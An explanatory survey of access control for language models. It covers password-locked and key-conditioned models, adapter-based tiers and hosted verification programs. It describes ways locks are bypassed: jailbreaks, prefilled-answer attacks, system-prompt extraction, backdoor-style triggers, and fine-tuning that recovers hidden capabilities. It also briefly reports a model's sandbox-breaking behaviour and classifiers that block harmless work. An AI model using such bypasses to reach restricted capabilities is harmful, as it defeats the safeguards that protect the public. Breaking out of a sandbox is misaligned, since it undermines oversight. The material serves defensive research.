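# Access control in large language models: prompt credentials, separate adapters and modules, and single-checkpoint keys

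## What access control in a language model has to do

Access control limits each person's use of a resource, such as a computer file or account, to what they have permission to do. In a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a developer uses it to give some users capabilities or knowledge that others do not get. A vetted virologist might get detailed help with viral genetics while the public gets textbook biology. A hospital's doctors might ask a model about patient records that visitors to the hospital's website cannot access. Each level of permission is called an access tier.

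Much of the interest in access control comes from dual-use capabilities, which can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, point out that the knowledge behind vaccine manufacture overlaps with that behind biological weapons, and that the skills for securing a network overlap with those for breaking into one. A developer that cannot tell users apart must either give everyone the capability and accept some misuse, or give it to no one and lose the benefit. Confidentiality is another motive. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, include private and licensed data among the things a developer may want to reserve for authorised users.

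### Weights, adapters and experts

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this mostly by multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of numbers, whose entries are the model's weights, or parameters. During training, the developer feeds in text, measures how far the model's predictions were from the token that actually came next (the loss), and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Pretraining does this on a very large, general body of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. The checkpoint is the saved file or files containing the weights. Anyone with the checkpoint and enough hardware can run the model and fine-tune it further.

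A language model's knowledge of viruses is spread across weights that it also uses for grammar, arithmetic and cooking, so an administrator cannot lock that knowledge as they would lock a folder. Most access control designs try to work around this, and many of them borrow one of two existing techniques.

The first technique is the LoRA adapter (the name stands for low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues devised as a cheap form of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the whole model and so produces a second checkpoint as large as the first. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and learns a small correction to it:

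W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses a small value for r, the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. With r = 16, B and A hold 65,536 weights each, so the correction has 131,072 weights, or about 0.8% of the original. However, a low-rank correction can change the matrix in only a limited number of directions, and Roland and colleagues caution that adapters may lack the capacity to learn capabilities at pretraining scale. The adapter appeals for access control because it is a separate file, which a provider can attach for one user and leave off for another.

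Mixture-of-experts models divide up the network. Modern language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which an attention block moves information between tokens and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward block with several parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. With eight experts and two active per token, each token passes through a quarter of the expert weights. The router is trained only to lower the loss, so there is no reason to expect one expert to hold all the model's knowledge of virology. A developer who wants to restrict a subject by leaving out an expert has to deliberately assign experts to particular kinds of data.

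### Knowledge and capability, refusal and inability

One hospital's records are a simple example of restricted knowledge. The developer knows exactly which documents contain it, and a model that never trained on them cannot work out a patient's test results from general medical knowledge. The developer can also easily check whether access control works by asking the model for facts from the records and counting the correct answers.

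Restricting a capability such as advanced virology is a matter of degree, unlike restricting a set of records. Roland and colleagues informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. The material that supports advanced virology is scattered through papers, textbooks and web pages that nobody has fully labelled. Some of it overlaps with biology that every user should have, and a strong model may use the remaining material to reconstruct part of what is missing.

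It also matters whether the model lacks a capability or only declines to use it. Roland and colleagues note that refusal training and output filters leave the capability intact, so people can still draw it out with jailbreaks (prompts that get around the refusal training) or further training. Unlearning adjusts a finished model's weights to erase a capability, but fine-tuning on a few examples can quickly bring it back.

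A tester learns little from seeing a model fail at virology. The informative test is to try to restore the capability and measure how much of it returns. Roland and colleagues fine-tune each model on 512 sequences of restricted text, about half a million tokens, and record the best score it reaches afterwards. Recovery by fine-tuning means regaining a restricted capability through further training, without the credential that would normally unlock it. This amount of text represents an adversary with modest resources, and the researchers expect one with more resources to recover more.

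### Three adversaries

How much a refusal is worth depends on who is trying to get past it.

The weakest adversary can send queries and read the responses but cannot access the weights. They can try jailbreaks, guess passwords, or split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. They can also collect many answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. The provider can log every attempt and close the account, so a refusal that is hard to bypass may be enough against this adversary.

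An authorised user who shares access poses a different problem, because the model works as the developer intended but the credential leaks. A secret string can be sent in a chat message, and an adapter, though a larger file, can be copied just as perfectly. It matters whether the developer can trace a leak to its source and revoke one user's access without changing anything for the others.

The strongest adversary has a copy of the model's weights. They may have downloaded it after an open-weight release (publication of a checkpoint so that anyone can download, run and alter it), stolen it, or received it legitimately to run the model on their own servers. They can delete any filter, fine-tune the model at will, inspect individual weights and make unlimited, unmonitored attempts to get past a restriction. A restriction works against them only if the weights lack the restricted capability,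 or if using that capability requires a key that they can neither find nor replace by training.

### A separate model for every tier

Keeping the relevant data out of training is a very strong way to restrict a capability, and developers already know how to do it. To support several access tiers, they would train a separate model from scratch for each tier, using the general data plus any restricted data its users may access. Roland and colleagues call this a gold standard for access control, and it is the first basis for comparison here. A model that never saw the restricted text has learned nothing from it that needs to be withheld, so a shared password does not help anyone who has only the filtered model.

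Roland and colleagues measure how much ability a model has lost with the compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training compute that a baseline needed to reach the same loss as the tested model. The baseline is an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 1 on some kind of text means the tested model predicts that text as well as the finished baseline does, and a ratio of 0.5 means it predicts the text only as well as the baseline did halfway through training.

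A small experiment used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, four of which were restricted. Filtering required training five models of 26 million parameters, one on the 44 open topics and four on the open topics plus one restricted topic each. The filtered model that was allowed stories about alien encounters scored 0.99 on them. On stories about deadlines, a topic kept out of training, filtering still left a ratio of 0.65.

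The 0.65 is above zero because predicting a story about a deadline mostly takes plain English and a sense of how stories go, and the open topics teach both. Even perfect filtering removes only what the restricted data alone could supply, so a cheaper method should not be expected to reach zero. Roland and colleagues found that filtering works better in larger models. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and full-data models widened on the removed material and stayed small on the rest.

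With enough data and compute, an adversary who holds the weights can still teach a filtered model part of what was filtered out. Filtering also depends on labels, so a virology paper that nobody labeled as virology stays in the training data. The main obstacle is cost, because each combination of permissions needs its own training run and deployment. Four restricted domains that a developer can grant independently allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and for the largest models even a second training run is very expensive.

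### A hosted model that checks accounts

The second yardstick is what the leading companies do today. Users reach a hosted model only through the provider's servers, without holding its weights. The provider checks who is asking, screens inputs and outputs, and relaxes the screening for people it has vetted. OpenAI and Anthropic have developed this further in cybersecurity than in any other field.

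OpenAI announced a pilot of its trusted access programme in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). In April it added tiers for people willing to authenticate themselves as defenders, and gave the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned for extra cyber capability. By late November trusted access had become part of a product suite named Daybreak, with two tiers, Blue and Red, above the standard one. Anthropic's counterpart, the Cyber Verification Program, has had three tiers since October.

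| Company | Tier | Who can apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported models |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Fewer refusals on newer models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra; access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, and to GPT-6 Cyber with a separate approval |
| Anthropic | Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities |
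| Anthropic | Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic | Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |

Daybreak controls access in two ways. For the general models, which other customers can also use, approval loosens the safeguards. The Cyber models are separate products that most customers cannot call. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the newest as a specialist in finding security flaws and confirming that an attacker could use them, trained to stay within the limits of an authorised test. OpenAI tells customers that approval takes effect only when an administrator has enabled Daybreak for particular users or projects and the request itself switches it on. A request names the model and the access programme in separate fields, so asking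 for Red access does not switch the model. OpenAI forbids customers to resell the access or build it into products for outsiders.

Anthropic first limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations instead of releasing it generally. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), launched in April, the company offered the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It later extended the project to about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Glasswing's existing members are now moving to the Specialized Access tier.

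In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. Both are the same underlying model. Anthropic explained at the launch that they differ in their classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 runs with some of these safeguards lifted.

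The current pair, released on November 9 with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), keeps the same arrangement. In most applications, flagged cybersecurity queries go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries go to the newer Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The screening still flags some harmless work, but less than before. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1.

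This holds up fairly well against people who can only send queries. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers. An external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on any kind of request, in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

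Accounts are best at limiting the sharing of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires identity checks, which for individuals means a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. In the upper two tiers, every administrator in the company's developer console takes up a seat, and an organisation that exceeds its seat limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Those tiers also require customers to turn off API keys, the easily shared strings that programs use to log in. Defense Access will bar them too from December 15, 2026. Anthropic can withdraw a customer's access at any time without affecting anyone else's.

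The accounts and classifiers sit outside the model, so they don't restrict someone who holds the weights. A thief who copied Fable's checkpoint would have Mythos. For the same reason, a developer who wants to publish weights can't use this approach. It also excludes an organisation that must run the model on its own machines for privacy, a limitation that El Feghali and colleagues stress.

### Where the control can sit

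Both yardsticks use an ordinary model, while the alternatives build the access tiers into the model itself. El Feghali and colleagues sort these alternatives by where the authorisation sits. The first kind uses a prompt credential, a secret string that the model has learned to treat as permission, as in the password-locked models of Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues. In the second kind, the developer puts the restricted material in a separate part of the network and withholds that part. It can be a LoRA adapter or a larger expert module, like those that Roland and colleagues train with their method, GRAM. The third kind relies on how the weights are arranged in a single checkpoint. In the Tiered Language Models of El Feghali and colleagues, a short key lists which blocks of weights to swap, and swapping them makes the same file compute a different function. The developer can publish every weight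 and keep only the key secret.

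## Credentials written in the prompt

A developer can build a prompt credential with ordinary fine-tuning. The training data contains two different answers to the same kind of request, one for when the request includes a secret string and one for when it doesn't, and the model learns to tell the two cases apart. The checkpoint keeps its size and architecture, and an authorised user only has to add the string to the input. Attackers use the same technique to plant what security researchers call a backdoor, tampering with the training data so that a trigger phrase sets off behaviour the developer never intended.

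### Training a model to respond to a string

AI developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, but these tests can miss capabilities that a model has and does not show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models with known hidden capabilities to see which testing methods found them. Their recipe for building these models also works as a template for access control.

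It needs a strong model and a weak one. For programming problems, the strong model was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on solutions from GPT-4. The weak one was Pythia-1B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained to imitate the strong one, so that it would at least attempt the problems. Both models wrote answers, and the researchers then fine-tuned the original DeepSeek model on the two sets together:

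D = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}

Here x is a problem, and the loss covers only the answer tokens. The trained model writes competent code when the password surrounds the problem. Otherwise, its code is about as bad as Pythia's. The model doesn't refuse users who lack the password, so they may not realize that anything is locked.

The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Of the weak examples, 80% contained a wrong password, such as a chess opening, a random identifier or a remark about swordfish, and the other 20% contained none. Without the wrong passwords, the model could have learned to treat any extra sentence around the problem as the password. The choice of password made very little difference.

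Giving each subject its own password worked less well. The model had to give the weak answer whenever the password belonged to another subject. This narrowed the gap between its performance with and without the right password, raising the weaker performance and lowering the stronger. The problem was greatest where the subjects were hard to tell apart, as when the researchers divided mathematics problems by difficulty, so it may also affect models with several access tiers.

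*Secure Your Model* (Ruixiang Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that refuses every instruction without the correct key prompt, so a copy should be useless to a thief who doesn't know the key. This protects the developer's property but leaves no public tier. *Locket* (2025) uses both kinds of password lock as baselines for its own design, which relies on adapters that make a model refuse.

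### Locking one subject with SudoLM

*SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to an access tier. Everyone can use the model, but one body of knowledge is reserved for people who hold a string called the SUDO key. The researchers make a key by picking ten tokens at random from the model's vocabulary and turning them back into text. The result is a jumble of word fragments from several languages that nobody would type by accident. The user puts the key before the question, in the system prompt, which is the part of the input that normally holds standing instructions.

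The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same input, one preferred and one rejected. SudoLM needs three kinds of pair:

| Input | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| SUDO key and a restricted question | Detailed answer | Refusal |
| The same restricted question alone | Refusal | Detailed answer |
| A public question | Detailed answer | Refusal |

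For each pair, DPO computes this loss:

L = −log σ( β [ log( f(a⁺|x) / f₀(a⁺|x) ) − log( f(a⁻|x) / f₀(a⁻|x) ) ] )

The input is x, the preferred answer is a⁺ and the rejected answer is a⁻. The model being trained gives an answer probability f, and a frozen copy made before training gives it probability f₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

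In one question from the medical data, a patient whose teeth feel rough after whitening suspects that the enamel has dried out. In the version with the key, the preferred answer is dental advice rather than a refusal. Before training, f and f₀ are equal, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the advice by 5 and lowers that of the refusal by 15, the difference is 20. Multiplying by β gives 2, σ(2) is about 0.88, and the loss drops to about 0.13.

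Without the key, the preferred and rejected answers swap. If the model ignored the key, lowering the loss with the key would raise the loss without it, and vice versa, so their average could never fall below 0.693. The model can lower both only by making its answer depend on the key's ten tokens. Liu and colleagues' loss formulas cover only the keyed questions and the public ones. Their description of the data also includes refusals without the key, and training has to include these because nothing else would teach the model to refuse.

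The finished model behaved as intended on this question. With the key, it said that enamel dehydration was possible and suggested a desensitising toothpaste. Without the key, it declined to answer and told the patient to consult a professional.

Liu and colleagues tested SudoLM in two scenarios, with three base models from Meta's Llama family. The first restricted medical knowledge as a whole, represented by about 7,320 patient questions with doctors' replies. The second restricted specific facts from TOFU, a collection of questions about 200 invented authors. Pretraining could not have covered these authors, so the researchers first trained the model on all of them and then restricted access to the facts about 20.

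A response counted as correct if the model answered or refused when it should have. The last two columns in this table are calculated from the precision and recall that the paper reports alongside accuracy.

| Base model | Medical accuracy | Author accuracy | Medical questions answered without the key | Author questions answered without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.7% | 96.1% | about 0.8% | about 17% |
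| Llama 2 13B | 100% | 98.1% | 0% | about 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 94.8% | about 0.5% | about 11% |

Accuracy overstates how well the models did in the author scenario, because only one test question in eleven called for a refusal and a model that answered everything would have scored 90.9%. Llama 2 7B answered roughly one restricted question in six, which is far too many for patient records. A likely reason is that a question about a restricted author looks just like one about an unrestricted author, while medical questions are easy to recognise.

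The lock only slightly reduced performance for authorised users. With the key, the Llama 3 version scored 92.5 out of 100 on medical answers judged by GPT-4, compared with 91.8 for a copy fine-tuned on the medical data without a lock. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 65.2% to 63.9%.

### Why a learned association is not a password check

A website typically checks a password by computing a fixed-length code from what the user typed and comparing it with a stored one. A single wrong character makes the check fail, whatever else the request contains. A language model has no such step, and the key's tokens pass through the same layers as the rest of the prompt and shift the next token's probabilities. Training makes the model behave correctly on the examples it sees, but nobody specifies how it should respond to other strings.

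Guessing a ten-token key at random is impractical because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, possible keys. Liu and colleagues tried ten random wrong keys at each of three lengths and report that the models refused every restricted question in both scenarios. That is hard to reconcile with the author questions that were answered without a key. Random keys are wrong in nearly every position, so the test doesn't show what happens when nine of ten tokens are right. An attacker also doesn't need the key if another input has the same effect on the model.

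The trigger doesn't have to be a string. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained models to solve mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish with a different notation, or the other way round. Fine-tuning unlocked these models as easily as the ones with passwords. The model learns to detect a pattern in the input, and the developer can't be sure exactly which one. The model can also fail to recognize a genuine key. When Liu and colleagues put the SUDO key in the user's message instead of the system prompt, the fine-tuned model treated it as a puzzle and tried to identify the languages in it.

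Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a more serious mistake when they rebuilt SudoLM for *Chain-of-Authorization*, using permission labels in the system prompt instead of a random key. Their questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and each subject had its own label. Even without an attack, users with no permission got answers to 4% to 18% of the questions, depending on the base model, while users with permission for the wrong subject got answers to 79% to 100%. The models had apparently learned to detect that a permission was present but not to check which one it was.

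This finding comes from researchers promoting a competing method, and SudoLM was designed for one key and two levels of access. Their Llama version answered only 24% of the questions correctly for users with the right label, about the same as guessing, so its training had probably gone badly. The other two versions scored little better. Still, the finding is consistent with the trouble Greenblatt and colleagues had with separate passwords for each subject.

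Prompting alone can sometimes bring out a locked capability without the password. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter, Teun van der Weij and colleagues tested ordinary password-locked models and a tougher kind that they trained with circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activations when the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the full hidden capability of both kinds. Activation steering, which adds a chosen set of numbers to the activations while the model runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the capability of the circuit-broken model.

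The multiple-choice result matters most for a hosted model, whose users can only send prompts. The programming result is more encouraging, and suggests that a developer can make the lock harder to bypass by changing the training. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to resist jailbreaks, and they consider their models a poor test of prompting attacks. Anyone who can fine-tune the model can unlock it more easily, since a few good demonstrations are often enough to restore the locked behaviour.

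All authorised SudoLM users hold the same fixed key, so if it leaks, its appearance in a prompt doesn't show who leaked it. Replacing the key means retraining the model and sending a new key to the other authorised users.

### Letting the provider supply the credential

A provider that hosts the model can limit credential sharing by checking the user's account in the usual way and then adding the credential to the system prompt on its own server. Users never see the credential, so they can share only their login, and the provider can revoke access one account at a time. The server also has to remove any copy of the credential that a user types in, because people can sometimes get a model to reveal its system prompt.

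*sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025), not to be confused with SudoLM, hides the user's status in the wording of the question instead of using a fixed string. The server first authenticates the user. A small language model then rewrites the question with a bias towards one of two vocabularies, one for trusted experts and one for the public. Both vocabularies include the 500 most common words, and the researchers randomly assign half the tokens of rarer words to each.

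While the small model rewrites an expert's question, the server subtracts 10 from the score of every token in the public half. Because scores are exponential, each of those tokens becomes about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times less likely relative to the others. When a member of the public asks, the server penalizes the experts' half instead. In one example, the expert's version of a physics question asks which property is "essential" for two kinds of magnetism, and the public version asks which is "necessary". The rewriting preserves meaning fairly well, as OpenAI's o1 model answered 89.2% of a set of test questions correctly in their original wording and between 88% and 89% after biased rewriting.

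The researchers then fine-tuned larger models to answer restricted questions in the experts' wording and refuse them in the public's wording. They used medicine and law as stand-ins for dangerous subjects. GPT-4o refused at least 99.8% of the public's restricted questions on every test set, including sets unlike its training data, and answered 85% to 99% of the experts' questions. GPT-4.1 mini was much less reliable, refusing only 57% and 64% of the public's questions on two medical test sets.

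Saha and colleagues also attacked the models by giving them the opening words of a forbidden answer and asking for the rest. This worked less than 1% of the time on GPT-4o with the public wording. The same kind of attack worked 93% of the time with the experts' wording, which is good evidence that the model relied on the hidden signal. Knowing how the vocabularies are divided doesn't help an outsider, because the server rewrites every question before the model receives it. The protection fails if someone steals an expert's login or can query the large model directly.

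Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, puts a key-dependent step inside the model's computation. Just before a model chooses its next token, it holds a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which the output layer turns into a score for each token. K-OTG scrambles this list for unauthorised requests. The scrambler is a product of simple operations:

T = P S H₁ H₂ H₃

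P reorders the numbers, S flips the signs of some of them, and each H is a reflection that mixes them. For example, reordering and sign flips alone might turn (3, 1, −2) into (1, 3, 2). Each operation preserves the vector's length (its norm) and can be undone exactly, but the output layer was trained on unscrambled states and produces nonsense from scrambled ones. The server derives a new T for each request from a secret, the user's role and a random number. If the key is right, the server applies the inverse of T to cancel the scrambling. However, the published formula for authorised requests shows only the inverse, without the scrambling it should cancel, so it is unclear how the system returns to the normal hidden state.

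Khan also fine-tunes the model with LoRA on pairs like those for the other prompt credentials. The proper answer follows a prompt with a key, and a marker that means "blocked" follows a prompt without one. Three keys cover general, programming and mathematics requests. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the right key produced a useful answer for 93% to 96% of prompts, and a wrong key did so for at most 8%. The tests used only 20 examples from each of three standard datasets, and the extra step slowed the model by about 40%.

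In everyday use, K-OTG hardly depends on the scrambling. Ordinary software outside the model does a real password check. It either looks for an exact match to a key in the prompt or takes the user's role from the account system, and it returns the blocked marker to everyone else without generating any text. Khan recommends letting the account system set the role, and assumes that nobody can remove the added step from the server.

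The server checks the account, so the model doesn't have to work out who the user is. The model still has to recognise questions about the restricted subject, however they are phrased, and refuse them when the user lacks permission. Li and colleagues train their own models to write out this check before answering. The server puts the user's permissions in the system prompt, and the model states which permission the question needs, which ones the user has, and whether they match. The training data includes users with the right permission, the wrong one, and none.

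Without an attack, users with the wrong permission got answers to at most 0.14% of the WMDP questions. Users with no permission got no answers from two of the three models, but the smallest model answered 6.5% of their questions. The written reasoning affected whether the model answered. When the researchers inserted a false statement that the permissions did not match, the model refused authorised users every time. Authorised users got less accurate answers when the model had many subjects to tell apart. On MMLU, which has 57 subject labels, the Llama version answered 62.9% of their questions correctly, against 69.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

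A server that knows who is asking could also run different weights for different users. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the simplest solution is to keep two models, one with safety training and one without, but object to the cost. They note that low-rank adapters would reduce the cost but still leave the public's model open to jailbreaks.

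## LoRA adapters that unlock or block capabilities

A developer can keep restricted material out of the base model and put it in an unlocking adapter, which the server attaches only for users with permission. Jailbreaking the base model cannot expose the material, because the model does not contain it. The developer can instead leave the capability in the base model and train a blocking adapter that makes the model refuse to use it. The server attaches this adapter for users without permission. Saha and colleagues' objection applies to blocking adapters, because the public's model still has the capability.

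### One adapter for each set of permissions

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan et al., 2024) gives the example of a hospital where a cardiologist and a finance officer both ask what the average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist is allowed to read appointment notes and patient records, so the model can answer from what individual patients paid. The finance officer is allowed to see payroll and supply costs, and gets an answer based on the hospital's own costs that contains no patient details.

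To build such a system, the developer sorts the documents into groups that need the same permission, splitting large groups so that each adapter is quick to train. The developer then freezes the base model and trains one LoRA adapter on each group. Each document affects only its own group's adapter, so an adapter can have the same permissions as the documents it was trained on.

The server also has to work out which adapter suits a question. A small language model turns sample texts from every group into lists of 768 numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for texts on similar subjects. Linear discriminant analysis then shortens these lists in the way that best separates the groups. A Gaussian mixture model treats the shortened lists as points and describes them as overlapping bell-shaped clouds, one for each adapter. The server converts each new question to a point in the same way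 and ranks the adapters by how dense their clouds are there.

Finally, the server rules out every adapter the user isn't allowed to use and attaches the highest-ranked one that remains. Ordinary software applies the permissions, so a bad ranking makes the answer worse but doesn't cause a leak.

The researchers tested this on pages from 21 websites, including a travel booking site and several scientific publishers, and treated each site as a separate permission. They gave the model the first half of a document and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. For users without access to a site, the server had to use the best of the other 20 adapters.

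| Base model | Perplexity with access | Perplexity without access | Correct adapter ranked first | Perplexity, top two averaged | Perplexity, top three averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 77% | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 69% | 588 | 1,456 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 81% | 19.5 | 25.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 75% | 34.8 | 43.0 |

Mistral's perplexity was far lower with access (1.9) than without it (28.2), but the experiment's design may account for part of this gap. Each adapter had trained on its documents ten times, so a perplexity near 1 mostly shows that the adapter had memorised them. Testing memorisation is fair for patient records but less informative for a capability such as virology. Also, the model without access was using an adapter for the wrong website, which may have made its predictions worse than those of the plain base model.

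Choosing the right adapter is harder than enforcing the permissions. Mistral's perplexity would have been 1.4 if the server had always picked the correct adapter. The correct one was among the top three at least 93% of the time, but averaging adapters ruined the predictions, raising Gemma's perplexity from 3.1 to 1,456. In three of the four models, averaging the top two was worse than having no access to the correct one. A likely reason is that each adapter learned its correction separately. Averaging two of them halves the correction the model needs and adds half of another it doesn't need.

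Separate adapters also make it easier to delete data. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital removes the records and retrains one adapter. Fleshman and colleagues found that retraining one adapter could take up to 80 times less computation than fine-tuning on the whole collection again. After retraining, Mistral's perplexity on the deleted documents rose from 1.4 to 15.4.

To fit the mixture model, somebody has to gather sample texts from every group, even though the groups are meant to keep those texts apart. *SEQR* (2025) needs no trained router or shared data, because it chooses the adapter that produces the largest activations for a given input. *AC-LoRA*, a design for company chatbots, stores embeddings of the documents each adapter was trained on. It selects adapters by comparing these embeddings with the question and checking the user's permissions.

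### Users with several permissions

A doctor may need both cardiology and oncology records, which brings back the problem of combining adapters. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, tried three ways of doing it:

- **Activate** attaches both adapters and averages their activations while the model runs.
- **Merge** combines the weights of the two adapters in advance to make a single adapter.
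- **Union** trains a new adapter on the cardiology and oncology records together.

Union worked best, but ten groups of records allow 1,023 different combinations, each of which could need its own adapter. The researchers expect real organisations to use far fewer. Union also loses some of the advantage in deleting data, because the same record may have been used to train many adapters.

Jayaraman and colleagues define correct access control by which weights the server uses. Every response must come only from general weights and from weights trained on data that the user may read. The server looks up the user's permissions itself, and the user can't edit them. An engineer can therefore prove that the design is correct without reading any of the model's answers. An auditor still needs to check that the software follows the design, and for this the researchers propose a measure called access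 advantage:

A = average over q of [ r(q, Sᵤ) − r(q, Sᵥ) ]

The auditor picks questions q about one set of records and asks each one twice, first as a user with permission for those records (Sᵤ) and then as a user whose permissions don't overlap with the first user's (Sᵥ). The score r, between 0 and 1, measures how well the response reflects the restricted data. The system passes if A is above a chosen threshold.

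One version of this measure, the utility gap index, uses answer quality as the score. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions they divided into ten subjects. For users with permission for two subjects, the gap in exactly correct answers was 0.59 with Union, 0.20 with Activate and 0.18 with Merge. Merge had a larger gap than Activate for users with more than two subjects, and only Union still had a large gap for users with more than four.

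A small gap does not necessarily mean the access control failed. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, the gap was close to zero. The researchers had divided the questions into ten groups with a clustering algorithm, and the groups were so alike that an adapter trained on one could answer questions from another about as well. The server still withheld the right records, but a user could get the ability to answer medical questions from any of the ten adapters.

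Jayaraman and colleagues therefore prefer their other version, the domain distinguishability index. It uses membership inference attacks, which guess from a model's predictions whether a text was in its training data. A score of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance at telling the active adapter's training texts from another group's, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. With one adapter active, scores were between 0.93 and 1.00 on four datasets. On PubMedQA they ranged from 0.77 to 1.00, depending on the attack and the model.

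These scores are good evidence that the server attached the right adapter, but privacy researchers would call the same result a leak, because anyone who can query the adapter may be able to tell whether a particular patient's record was in its training data. This matters little if the user is allowed to read all the records anyway, but more if the hospital meant to share only general lessons from them.

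Keeping the data apart has other drawbacks. *DOMBA*, which proposes a different access-control method, warns that training a separate model for each access level may leave each one with too little data to be useful. Adapters share a base model, which should help with general knowledge, but they can't learn from each other's records. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training and maintaining adapters takes more work as the number of roles grows.

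People other than the person asking may also read the answer. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that a fine-tuned model should inherit the permissions of its training data, and that every intended recipient of an output must have access to everything that went into it. Under this rule, if a doctor asks for an email to the finance office, the server should attach only adapters that both may use.

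### Adapters that make a model refuse

Lipeng He, Vasisht Duddu and N. Asokan designed *Locket* for companies that want to sell a chatbot's features separately. A customer might pay for mathematics but not for writing database queries. When the customer logs in, the server attaches a blocking adapter for each feature they haven't bought. The model never receives a credential, so attackers have no secret string to guess or steal, although customers can still share their logins.

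A blocking adapter for mathematics has to make the model refuse mathematics problems however the user phrases them, and leave everything else alone. The training loss has a part for each of these aims:

L = L_utility + L_robust

The utility part penalises any difference between the model's predictions on ordinary conversations and those of the frozen base model. The robust part uses latent adversarial training. Jailbreaks work by finding words that push the model's internal activations away from a refusal. Latent adversarial training changes those activations directly instead of searching for the words.

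For each problem x, the training program looks for a disturbance δ that makes the model as likely as possible to give the correct solution. It adds δ to the activations at several layers, and a fixed limit keeps δ small. It then trains the adapter to refuse with the disturbance still in place:

L_robust = −log f(c | x, δ) − log( 1 − f(r | x, δ) )

Here c is a fixed apology telling the user they are not authorised, r is the correct solution, and f is the probability the model gives to each. Suppose the undisturbed model gives the apology a probability of 0.9 and the solution 0.01. The loss is then about 0.12. If the disturbance changes these to 0.2 and 0.5, the loss rises to 2.30, and training adjusts the adapter to reduce it.

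A customer who lacks access to several features needs several blocking adapters at once. The server adds the adapters' corrections together, and each one pushes the model towards the same apology. In early tests, their combined effect was so strong that the model replied "Sorry, sorry" to every prompt, even for features that should have worked.

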